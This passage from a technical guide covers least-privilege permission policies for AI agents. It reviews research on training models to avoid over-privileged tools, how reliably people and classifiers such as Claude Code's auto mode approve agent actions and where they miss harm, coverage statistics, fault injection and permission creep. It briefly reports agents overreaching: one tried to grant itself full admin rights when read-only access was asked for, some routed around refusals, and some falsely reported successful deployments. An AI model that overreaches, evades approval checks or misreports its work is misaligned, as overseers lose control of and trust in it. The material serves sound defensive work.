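The over-privileged rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. The training scenarios were separate from the test scenarios, but in both a weaker tool failed once and then worked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning that a second attempt succeeds. During a longer outage, an agent trained this way might still use a stronger tool after trying each weaker one.

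Real tasks often do require writing files or contacting outside services, so an agent also has to recognise when more authority is appropriate. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks with differing needs. They scored each run from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: writing, executing code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and making lasting changes. If $z$ is the highest level the run reached on each and $z_{\text{req}}$ the level that is sufficient for the task, the excess is

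$$\Delta = \max(z - z_{\text{req}},\, 0),$$

calculated separately for each kind. Deleting a file would count as excess in a task that only asks for a summary, but not in one that asks for the deletion. The training penalised excess and rewarded finishing the task, so the model couldn't score well by doing nothing.

Tu and Tu tested the model on 500 tasks not used in training, with several attempts at each. Safe success, meaning that the agent completed the task correctly without exceeding its authority, rose from 64.36% to 98.48% of attempts. Attempts that exceeded the necessary authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These results are for the best of three training runs. In a smaller comparison of the three, the selected model reached 97.6% safe success and the other two reached about 86%.

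The improvement did not automatically carry over to unfamiliar situations. The table shows how often the model made over-privileged choices in Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios.

| Version of the model | Standard prompt | Prompt asking for least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| After 400 more tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% |

With the standard prompt, the first round of training made almost no difference. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them based on the kinds of situation in the benchmark, including temporary failures. That helped, particularly with the prompt, which suggests that a team should state the rule even to a model trained to follow it.

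Tu and Tu describe such training as "a complement rather than a replacement" for permission checks, since a trained preference gives no guarantee. Even with the best combination of training and prompt, the agent still used a stronger tool unnecessarily in 145 of the 544 scenarios. Training can reduce the number of excessive requests a team has to review, but the policy still has to block the rest.

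## Who approves an added permission, and how well

Once a team has found the narrowest rule that would end a denial, someone has to decide whether to accept it, usually the person using the agent. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in use in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 14 let users write rules in advance, and none relied on a model alone. Anthropic has since made a model the usual approver in Claude Code.

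| Who decides | Information available | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A person at each request | The proposed command, and what the person knows about the task | Approving out of habit, or without understanding the command |
| A rule the user wrote earlier | The kind of action, such as deleting or spending | Covering cases the user didn't foresee, or leaving the decision open |
| A model | The user's request and the proposed action, or the user's past decisions | Missing effects that the command doesn't reveal, or reading consent into a vague request |

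### A person at each request

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic links these rates to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

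A high approval rate doesn't prove this by itself, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 3 requests in every 100 deserve a refusal. Someone who reads everything and refuses exactly those three approves 97% of requests, and so does someone who refuses three at random, though the second person catches only 3% of the bad requests on average. A researcher has to know which requests were bad to tell these two people apart.

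Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who were working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because most testers who had seen few prompts also failed to refuse the command. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files, because they were working in an environment built for the study.

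Another explanation is that the prompts don't tell people enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and some had both problems. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often prompts work, because people seldom report damage they prevented.

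Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle these requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline.

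Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, and that a tool shouldn't treat it as proof of what the user wants. Their evidence comes from volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and they may well overstate how carefully they read requests. About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. So the first approval of an unusual deletion is probably better evidence of a considered decision than repeated approval of a familiar command.

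### Rules written in advance

A user could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

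One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Result | Person approves every action | Model screens actions first | User writes rules first |
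|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the participant saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The second group's results don't show how well a model decides alone, because the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants.

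Participants deferred most decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, they approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules permitted only 15. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule there would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but the participants couldn't know that when they wrote their rules.

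The rule-writers' higher approval rate at the prompts is harder to interpret because they saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so those with the firmest objections often never saw one. Still, in 56 cases, a participant had said before the simulated day that the assistant should never take a particular action, but then received a prompt for it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases, so a rule based on their stated preference would have been stricter than one based on their approvals.

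The study used broad categories and a single day with nothing at stake, so developers writing rules for particular folders might do better. But the team still has to decide each time an agent reaches an "ask" entry in its policy, and an overnight run may have to stop until someone answers.

Developers' own rules can fail in the opposite way, by approving too much in advance. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands. It also found that 5% had rules allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python. Interpreter rules are nearly as broad because a Python program can run almost anything.

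### A model that predicts the user's answer

The predictor in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* learned from 7,563 decisions by 181 people about whether an assistant could share particular data. It combined each person's past decisions with those of people who had answered similarly.

The predictor was 66.9% accurate for people with no recorded decisions. People had agreed to share in 69.3% of the decisions, so a program that always said yes would have scored higher, but it would also have shared everything people wanted to withhold. The predictor would have shared 30.6% of that information with no history and 15.2% with the full history.

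The predictor can also answer only when it is confident and leave other requests to the user. This raised its accuracy from 85.1% to 94.4%, but it then answered only about a quarter of the requests.

All these figures measure agreement with the user, who may be wrong. The study included some requests for data that the task did not need. When participants mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, though often only for that one task. No participant gave the right permission for every type of data. A predictor that copied these answers would grant the same unnecessary permissions and still count as accurate.

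### A model that judges each action

Claude Code's auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised, and doesn't predict whether the user would approve it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code has started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without further checks. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and leaves out tool results because they might contain planted instructions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something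 else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

In Anthropic's first published tests, 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees were wrongly blocked. In a sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, 17% of the dangerous actions were missed. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Sometimes it treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one. A person who turns a single approval into a broad rule makes much the same mistake.

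*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target or the acceptable risk uncertain. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, more than a third were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. The table compares the paper's results with Anthropic's.

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
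|---|---|
| 52 real cases of agents going too far (Anthropic, March) | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out (Anthropic, March) | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues, April) | 81.0% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions the classifier examined (Ji and colleagues, April) | 70.3% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers (Anthropic, August) | 11% |
| Attacks designed with the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements (Anthropic, August) | 7% |

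The results vary so much mainly because the tests used different material. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, whereas Ji and colleagues chose cases where the limits of the user's permission were unclear. In their test, the classifier also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions it examined. Requests for an added permission may often resemble these unclear cases, because nobody has yet decided whether the agent should have the access. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, so the current version might do better on unclear cases.

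The model did far better than people on plainly dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. But an action can be unnecessary without looking dangerous. Auto mode sometimes catches attempts to grant more access than needed. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it. However, auto mode missed nearly all the boundary crossings in Li and colleagues' tests of Conleash.

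*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The command looked the same whether or not the tool was harmful, so the classifier couldn't detect the harm from the command's text. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% in a separate setup with no approval. The test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model, so 62.7% isn't an error rate for the product, but another model would have the same difficulty.

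### How a wrong approval becomes a rule

A mistaken approval lets the agent take an action once, but if the tool saves the approval as a rule, or the team later drafts a policy from the approved actions, the agent can take it in every future run. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" choices keep widening an agent's permissions, and that current systems have no principled way to narrow them again.

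Repeated requests make this worse, because a saved approval is permanent but an ordinary refusal settles only one request. Suppose a reviewer refuses an unnecessary permission with probability $c$ each time, and the agent asks for it in $k$ separate runs. The chance that the reviewer approves it at least once is

$$1 - c^k.$$

With $c = 0.6$, roughly the rate at which Yan's first group blocked overreach, the chance of approval is 40% after one request and 78% after three. If the tool saves the first approval, nobody reviews the permission again unless it is a lease. This calculation crudely treats each decision as independent. A reviewer may remember an earlier refusal and repeat it, or may tire of the question and give in.

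Saving firm refusals as deny rules would prevent some of these approvals, but the team has to be clear about what it is refusing. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. A deny rule for a password file keeps the agent out of that file, but a team that doesn't want the agent to use the password at all also has to block other ways of getting it.

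Mistaken approvals also remain when the approver changes. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, but Anthropic leaves them in the user's settings, so they apply again if the user switches to another mode.

Yan suggests that a tool could look for patterns in repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, if someone keeps approving messages to one colleague, the tool could offer to allow messages to that colleague only. This seems to conflict with Salerno and colleagues' warning, because the repeated approvals may have been careless clicks. The confirmation helps only if users give it more thought than they gave the original prompts. A team could therefore ask for it after the run, when nobody is waiting for the agent to continue.

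### Showing effects and reviewing requests together

An approver could judge an action better after seeing what it does. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which applies this idea to shell commands. Caper saves the state of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives a model a short report of the files the command changed, any credentials it read and any connections it attempted. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the saved state.

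Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that couldn't tell the two apart had to either allow harm or block safe work.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
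| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With only a prediction, the model blocked most of the safe work because it was still too uncertain. When it observed the effects, it allowed nearly all of that work and prevented most of the harm. But this improvement depended on the approver. With the report, a weaker model blocked far fewer safe twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

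These approvers were all models, so the experiment can't show how much people would benefit. Shen and colleagues' test of Multiview is more encouraging on that point, since administrators made far fewer insecure fixes when they could see what else each fix would allow.

Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, shows users the effects of an agent's actions while interrupting them less often. It holds the agent's file changes in a temporary layer and lets the user review them together at the end. It asks in advance about access to sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. These prompts name the file and the operation, so the user's answer can become a rule for that path whatever command the agent uses. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, with almost the same success rate. These averages exclude the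 final review, which also takes time.

In another 11 tasks, ordinary commands had hidden destructive effects. After seeing a list of changed files, the agent undid the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes as normal in the other three. The user could still have rejected those changes at the end, but Zhong and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the damage.

A final review also comes too late for anything that has left the machine. When Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS on a different set of tasks, 21.2% ended in harm, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval system, partly because YoloFS can't take back a credential the agent has already sent. People may also not want to wait until the end. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since one early mistake can spoil the work that follows.

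People seem to give some larger decisions more thought. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is weak evidence for batching permission requests, because a user may reject a plan for being a poor solution even if it needs no excessive permissions.

A team can get some of the benefits of batching without delaying the agent. During the run, a developer approves single actions when the task needs them, within the trial's limits. The team reviews the proposed rules later, when it can see how often each request came up, what the agent did with the access, and what else each rule would allow. It needs that last piece of information because an effects report like Caper's covers only one run. If the documentation agent downloaded one harmless package, the report would list that package, but a rule for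 the whole registry would let the agent download any other package there.

Reviewing the rules together also makes it easier to spot the dangerous combinations that Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling is meant to prevent. Three developers who each approve one request on a different day could easily miss them.

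## Rare cases that the trial does not reach

A team can only review permissions that the agent has tried to use. If no trial run needed a permission, the policy will lack it, and the first real task that depends on it will fail. These missing permissions make up the coverage gap. A team can estimate the size of the gap and shrink it by staging rare situations. It can seldom be sure that it has closed the gap, so it also has to plan for later failures.

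### What 100 runs leave out

The documentation agent needs three of its 12 permissions only rarely. Suppose each run needs a given permission with probability $p$, whatever happened in the other runs. The chance that the permission turns up at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Permission | How often a run needs it | Chance of appearing in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
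| Package-registry access | 1 in 20 | 99.4% | 59 |
| Release upload | 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| Rollback | 1 in 400 | 22% | 1,197 |

The chance that all three appear is only about 14%, so the policy will probably be incomplete after 100 runs. Even so, the next run will probably go well, because it fails only if it needs a permission that all the earlier runs happened not to need. The chance of that is about

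$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{100} \approx 0.0003+0.0037+0.0019 \approx 0.6\%.$$

Over a longer period the picture is much worse. If the three needs arise independently of one another, the chance of at least one breakage in the next $m$ runs is

$$1-\prod_i\Bigl(1-(1-p_i)^{100}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^m\bigr]\Bigr).$$

For the next 1,000 runs, this comes to about 82%. Most of the risk comes from rollback, which has a 71% chance of being absent from the trial and then needed in those runs. The team should expect about one breakage over the 1,000 runs if it adds each missing permission after the first denial, and about six if it adds none.

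### Two estimates from the log

In practice the team doesn't know the probabilities and has to work from its log. The simpler method uses a stretch of runs in which nothing new came up. Suppose the team fixes the policy and the next $n$ runs need nothing outside it. If the true breakage rate were $r$, the chance of such a quiet stretch would be $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

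which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 100 quiet runs, the team can say that at most about 3% of runs will break. The true rate may be far lower. If rollback is the only missing permission, it is 0.25%, but the team would need 1,200 quiet runs to bring the bound down to that level. The count has to start after the last change to the policy.

The other method uses the permissions that the trial barely caught. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing. Böhme compares a tester to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest. Common species reveal almost nothing about the species still to be found, whereas a large number of species seen only once suggests that many more remain. For permissions, the Good-Turing estimate of the rate of new needs is

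$$\hat{U}=\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of permissions that exactly one run used. Suppose that in 100 runs the documentation agent used the registry five times, uploaded one release and never rolled anything back. Then $f_1=1$ and the estimate is 1%. The true rate is 0.25%, since only rollback is missing.

Averaged over many such trials, the estimate would be correct, at about 0.6%. A single trial of this size is much less reliable, because with so few rare permissions the estimate will be exactly zero about half the time. In nearly all of those trials, the policy would still lack at least one permission. A team that gets a zero should therefore rely on the $3/n$ bound. Estimating how many permissions are missing is harder. Chao2, a formula in Böhme's survey, would give a total of 11 in this example, one fewer than the true number.

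To use Good-Turing, the team also has to log every permission each run used, including those the policy already allowed. It should count two accesses as the same permission if the policy's rules don't distinguish them. If it counted exact file names, a randomly named temporary file would look like a new need in every run.

A single run can also need several new permissions. If a failed release is the first run to need both upload and rollback, $f_1$ is 2 and the estimate is 2%, although only one run in 100 was unusual. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, avoid this by counting the runs that contain at least one permission seen in no other run, which gives 1%. They count pieces of program code rather than permissions, but the arithmetic is the same. In their example, the 100th run of a program enters a rarely used branch with about a thousand new pieces of code.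 The Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability, while theirs rises from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. It should suit agents too, because recovering from a failure often takes several permissions that ordinary work doesn't.

### When the estimates fail

Both estimates assume that runs are independent and that future runs will resemble those in the trial. Böhme adds that an estimate covers only what the tests can reach. If deployments to the practice site never fail, the agent will never need to roll one back there, so another thousand runs would provide no evidence about rollback.

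The tasks may change after the trial. A trial held between two releases contains no uploads, so it could produce a reassuring bound just before release week, when the agent needs to upload. A new model version can also make the log out of date, even if the tasks stay the same.

Runs can also depend on one another. Suppose the team took ten tasks and ran each ten times. If the task alone determined which permissions a run needed, the team would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 26% instead of 3%. Agents do vary between runs of the same task, so the 90 repeat runs add some information, but less than runs of 90 new tasks would.

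Deliberately looking for gaps creates another problem because it changes how often rare needs appear. Böhme studied this with a testing tool that concentrates on inputs similar to those that have already revealed something new. In the first few hours, the estimates of how much remained to be found were often far too low. In some programs, there seemed to be nothing left to find until the tool suddenly reached a new area. A team should therefore count staged failures separately from ordinary runs. Staged failures can help it find missing rules, but it needs ordinary runs to estimate how often a breakage will happen.

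### Why a rare denial can do more damage

Many rarely needed permissions are for recovery. An agent needs permission to roll back a deployment only after one has failed, which is uncommon in a working system. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the authority an agent needs may change as its work reveals new subgoals. Repairing a failed step is a subgoal that nobody mentioned in the original request.

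By that time the agent has usually changed something. If the policy blocks the documentation agent from downloading a package, the site doesn't build and readers continue to see the old version. But if the policy allows a deployment that fails halfway and then blocks the rollback, the agent can't repair the damage, and readers may see new pages with links to pages that don't exist yet.

A breakage rate hides this difference because it counts every breakage equally. If $c_i$ is the cost of a breakage caused by permission $i$, the expected cost for the next run is

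$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n c_i.$$

After the 100-run trial, blocked rollbacks account for about a third of the expected breakages. If a blocked rollback does ten times as much harm as a blocked download or upload, rollbacks account for 83% of the expected harm.

The team can reduce this harm before a failure occurs. For each permission that lets the agent change something, the team can consider also granting the permission needed to undo the change. The undo permission should still be narrow. An agent allowed to restore any earlier version of the site could bring back a page that the team removed because it contained a password, so the rule might allow it to restore only the version published just before the current one.

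### Filters that drop rare events

Some teams remove rare events from the log before they write rules. A frequency threshold such as AgentGuardian's can discard a legitimate rollback along with the anomalies. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that what their system learns may not cover rare but valid inputs.

The table shows what would happen if the documentation team kept only permissions used in at least three of its 100 runs.

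| Permission | Chance of reaching the policy without the filter | Chance with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Package-registry access | 99.4% | 88% |
| Release upload | 63% | 8% |
| Rollback | 22% | 0.2% |

The filter can also miss attacks, because how often an action occurs is a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. If someone plants an instruction on a page that the agent reads in every run, the resulting action will be common enough to pass.

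Filtering also invalidates the Good-Turing estimate. If the team removes every permission that appeared only once or twice, $f_1$ is zero and the log looks complete. The team should compute the estimate from the full log and have a person review each rare event. If the team first groups trivial differences, such as random file names, there should be few enough rare events for this to be practical.

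### Staged failures and old incidents

At ten runs a day, the documentation team would need about four months to complete 1,197 runs, and would still have a 5% chance of never seeing a rollback. Deliberately causing a deployment to fail would instead take an afternoon. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty communication between agents, explains more generally that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use.

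Engineers call this fault injection. Netflix popularized a version of it with its Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's live systems to check that the systems could handle them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents, with adjustable fault settings. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes MCP-Injector, which sits between an agent and its tools and can make a tool return wrong content, respond at the wrong time or send data in the wrong format. It also labels the responses it alters, which would help a team keep staged runs separate from ordinary ones.

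These tools test whether agents cope with failures, but a team can use the same faults to find missing permissions. For the documentation agent, the team could make the practice site reject an upload after half the pages have arrived. In other runs, the team could let the upload finish and then make the site fail to start. Each fault needs several runs, because the agent may recover differently each time.

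The team also has to inspect the site after each run. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tests how agents recover from faults, focusing on failures they don't report. An agent that falsely reports a successful deployment never asks for permission to roll it back, so the team could conclude from the log that the fault required no new permissions.

Past incidents are another source of rare cases. The team can search its tickets for failed deployments, recreate them on the practice site and give the agent the same error messages that people received. Recreating three old incidents produces as many rollbacks as the team could expect from 1,200 ordinary runs. The record of how a person fixed the problem is less useful for writing rules, since an administrator with full permissions may have used far more access than the repair required.

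### Generated tests and sandbox mining

A team can also have a program generate tests, which may reach cases that nobody thought of. *Mining Sandboxes* (Jamrozik, von Styp-Rekowsky and Zeller, 2016) describes BoxMate, a prototype that uses generated tests to build a sandbox for an Android app. A test generator first operates the app while BoxMate records every call to a sensitive function, such as one that reads the phone's location. During normal use, the sandbox then stops any sensitive call that the tests did not produce and asks the user about it. The paper reports that the testing phase takes less than an hour per app.

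In a dissertation also called *Mining Sandboxes*, Jamrozik (2018) tested 13 popular apps, exploring Snapchat for three and a half hours and the others for two. He derived two policies from each exploration. The broader one listed the sensitive calls the app could make. The narrower one also tied each call to the event that triggered it, so an app might be allowed to read the user's phone number only after the user pressed a particular button.

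For the broader policy, Snapchat stopped producing new calls in less than ten minutes, ten of the other apps within an hour, and the remaining two within two hours. The narrower policy took longer, and five apps had not levelled off when their time ran out. In four of those cases, this was mainly because BoxMate had linked background activity to whichever button it had pressed last.

Jamrozik then wrote 18 tests of ordinary use, such as searching for a product or sending a photo, and ran them against the policies. The broader policy raised two alarms, and the narrower one raised eight across five of the tests. He considers two alarms negligible and eight tolerable.

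A longer trial wouldn't always help, as the two alarms from the broader policy show. One came from eBay after the user signed in, which the test generator couldn't do without a password. The other came from a photo editor when it opened a picture from the memory card, where the generator had found none. More hours of exploration under the same conditions would have missed both behaviours. Jamrozik notes that a discovery curve may flatten because the generator has reached its limits, even though more behaviour remains to be found.

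His 18 tests also can't measure how the sandbox handles rare needs, because he chose them to represent what people most often do with each app. Each test took two to three hours to write, which helps explain why there were so few.

Jamrozik also compared two versions of Snapchat. The newer one used only two more kinds of sensitive call, but seven of its calls had not appeared in the exploration of the older version. A user who kept the old sandbox would have had to approve new access in four situations, including recording audio and sending a message. Comparing the total number of permissions is therefore a poor way to check whether an update has changed what a program needs.

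Other researchers later used the same method to detect malware. They ran generated tests on an original app and an altered copy, and flagged the copy if it made any sensitive call that the original had not. *Scaling Up* (Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) repeated this work on 4,076 pairs of apps instead of the original 102. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware that gets flagged, fell from 0.89 to 0.54. The method missed 1,170 of 1,337 samples from one family of unwanted advertising software.

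Each missed copy had made no new sensitive call during its tests. Either its harmful code never ran, or that code used only calls the original app also made. In the second case, a sandbox mined from the original would not have stopped the harmful code. A policy that never blocks an agent's legitimate work can still allow a great deal of harm.

A language model could generate tasks for an agent, much as BoxMate's generator produced taps on a screen. Jamrozik's results suggest checking what the practice environment contains. It should include working test accounts, files left over from earlier work, and services that sometimes fail.

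### A rule for switching to enforcement

When a team switches to enforcement, the policy starts to block actions if the trial was open, or developers stop waiting to answer the agent's requests if it was closed. In both cases, the team has to decide how much remaining risk it will accept. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that software certifiers set different thresholds for different levels of risk, and that each certificate state the conditions under which its guarantee holds. An agent's team could likewise set a threshold and state its conditions, then switch once it has met them.

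1. The team has written down the model version, the prompt, the tools and the kinds of task that the policy covers.
2. It has chosen the highest breakage rate it will accept, $r$, and has seen $3/r$ ordinary runs in a row without a new need. If a new legitimate need appears, the team adds a rule and starts counting again.
3. For each permission that changes something outside the agent's workspace, it has staged a failure and confirmed that the agent or another program can undo the change.
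4. Someone has examined every permission that only one run used.
5. The policy still blocks everything on the team's list of actions that it must deny.
6. The arrangements for later breakages work, and someone has tried them.

The second condition determines how long the trial lasts. The table assumes ten runs a day.

| Highest acceptable breakage rate | Quiet runs required | Time | Chance that those runs include a rollback |
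|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 6 days | 14% |
| 1% | 300 | 30 days | 53% |
| 0.25% | 1,200 | 120 days | 95% |

For the documentation agent, a rate of 1% seems reasonable, since most of its breakages only delay a page. The runs have about an even chance of including a rollback, but the staged failures in the third condition cover that case with less work than another 900 runs would. A team whose agent issues refunds should choose a lower rate. The actual confidence in these numbers is slightly below 95%, because every restart gives an incomplete policy another chance to pass.

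The team should keep counting runs after the switch. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a least-privilege system should be judged by its false denials and the burden on its users as well as the attacks it prevents. If the agent completes another 700 runs without needing a new permission, the bound falls from 1% to 0.3%. If the team changes the model or gives the agent a new kind of work, it should start a new count, although it can first replay the old tasks to find the obvious gaps quickly.

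### Preparing for later breakages

The best preparation is to arrange the work so that a denial can't leave it half done. The documentation agent could build the whole site in a separate folder and publish it in one final step. Any denial before that step would leave the old site untouched. The hosting service could also restore the previous version automatically if the new one fails to load, so the agent wouldn't need the rollback permission.

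Some tasks can't work this way, because they involve several services or send messages that nobody can take back. For these, the team can write a short program that checks the policy first. If the policy lacks a permission needed to finish or undo the task, the task doesn't start. The check covers only the permissions that someone has listed, so the agent also needs instructions for stopping safely when it is unexpectedly denied one. It should save its work, record which steps it has completed, and leave alone anything it can't finish. Without these instructions, it may try to get around the denial and make the damage worse.

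The agent then needs somewhere to send its request. The request should state which action the policy blocked and what is half done, because a developer who sees only "rollback denied" can't tell whether readers are looking at a broken site. The team should decide in advance who answers at night and how long the agent waits. If nobody replies in time, the agent makes its safe stop.

A few breakages can't wait for an ordinary review. Administrators handle these with emergency access, often called "break-glass" access after the glass cover on a fire alarm. The team prepares a small set of extra permissions for known kinds of emergency, and the person on call can turn them on for one run. The agent must not be able to turn them on itself, since an attacker who plants an instruction could easily make up an emergency. The access should expire after perhaps an hour. Turning it on should alert the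 rest of the team, and the system should record everything the agent does with it in a log that the agent can't change.

Whether a rare permission belongs in the ordinary policy or behind emergency access depends on how much harm it could do and how quickly the agent might need it. Restoring the previous version of a website is urgent when the site is broken and fairly harmless otherwise, so the documentation agent can hold that permission all the time. Overwriting a database from a backup could destroy a day's work, so it is usually worth waking someone to approve it. If no prepared permission covers an emergency, the person on call should make the repair from their own account rather than give the agent broad access under pressure.

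On the next working day, someone other than the person who granted emergency access should review how it was used and count each use as a breakage. If the team has used emergency access for the same step several times, the step has become part of the agent's normal work, and the team should write an ordinary rule for it.

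## How excess permissions build up and how to measure them

A rule that a team adds after a breakage usually stays in the policy permanently. If the rule is too broad or the work it served ends, nothing fails, so nobody asks to remove it. Excess permissions therefore build up even when nobody is careless. Parkinson and colleagues point out that individually reasonable additions can add up to far more authority than an agent needs.

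### A small model of permission creep

Suppose a team adds a rule after every breakage and never removes one. Let $E_k$ be the number of over-grants in the policy after $k$ breakages, and $x_k$ the number of unneeded permissions that come with the $k$-th rule. As long as the agent's tasks stay the same,

$$E_k = E_{k-1} + x_k, \qquad x_k \ge 0.$$

A rule that fits exactly adds no over-grants and a broad rule adds some, so the total can never fall. If a share $q$ of the rules are too broad, and each of those brings $g$ over-grants on average, the team should expect

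$$E_k = E_0 + qgk.$$

With invented values of $q = 0.4$ and $g = 5$, ten breakages add ten permissions that the agent needs and 20 that it doesn't. A 40% share is plausible, since administrators allowed too much access in 38.1% of the forum cases that Xu and colleagues studied.

A broad rule often covers needs that haven't arisen yet, which the model leaves out. Breakages therefore become rarer, and if the tasks never change, the excess eventually levels off. A team that tracks only breakages would think its policy was improving.

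The model also leaves out changes in the agent's tasks. Dropping a task turns its permissions into over-grants. The excess shrinks only when someone removes a permission or when a new task needs one that the agent already holds by accident.

### Android apps

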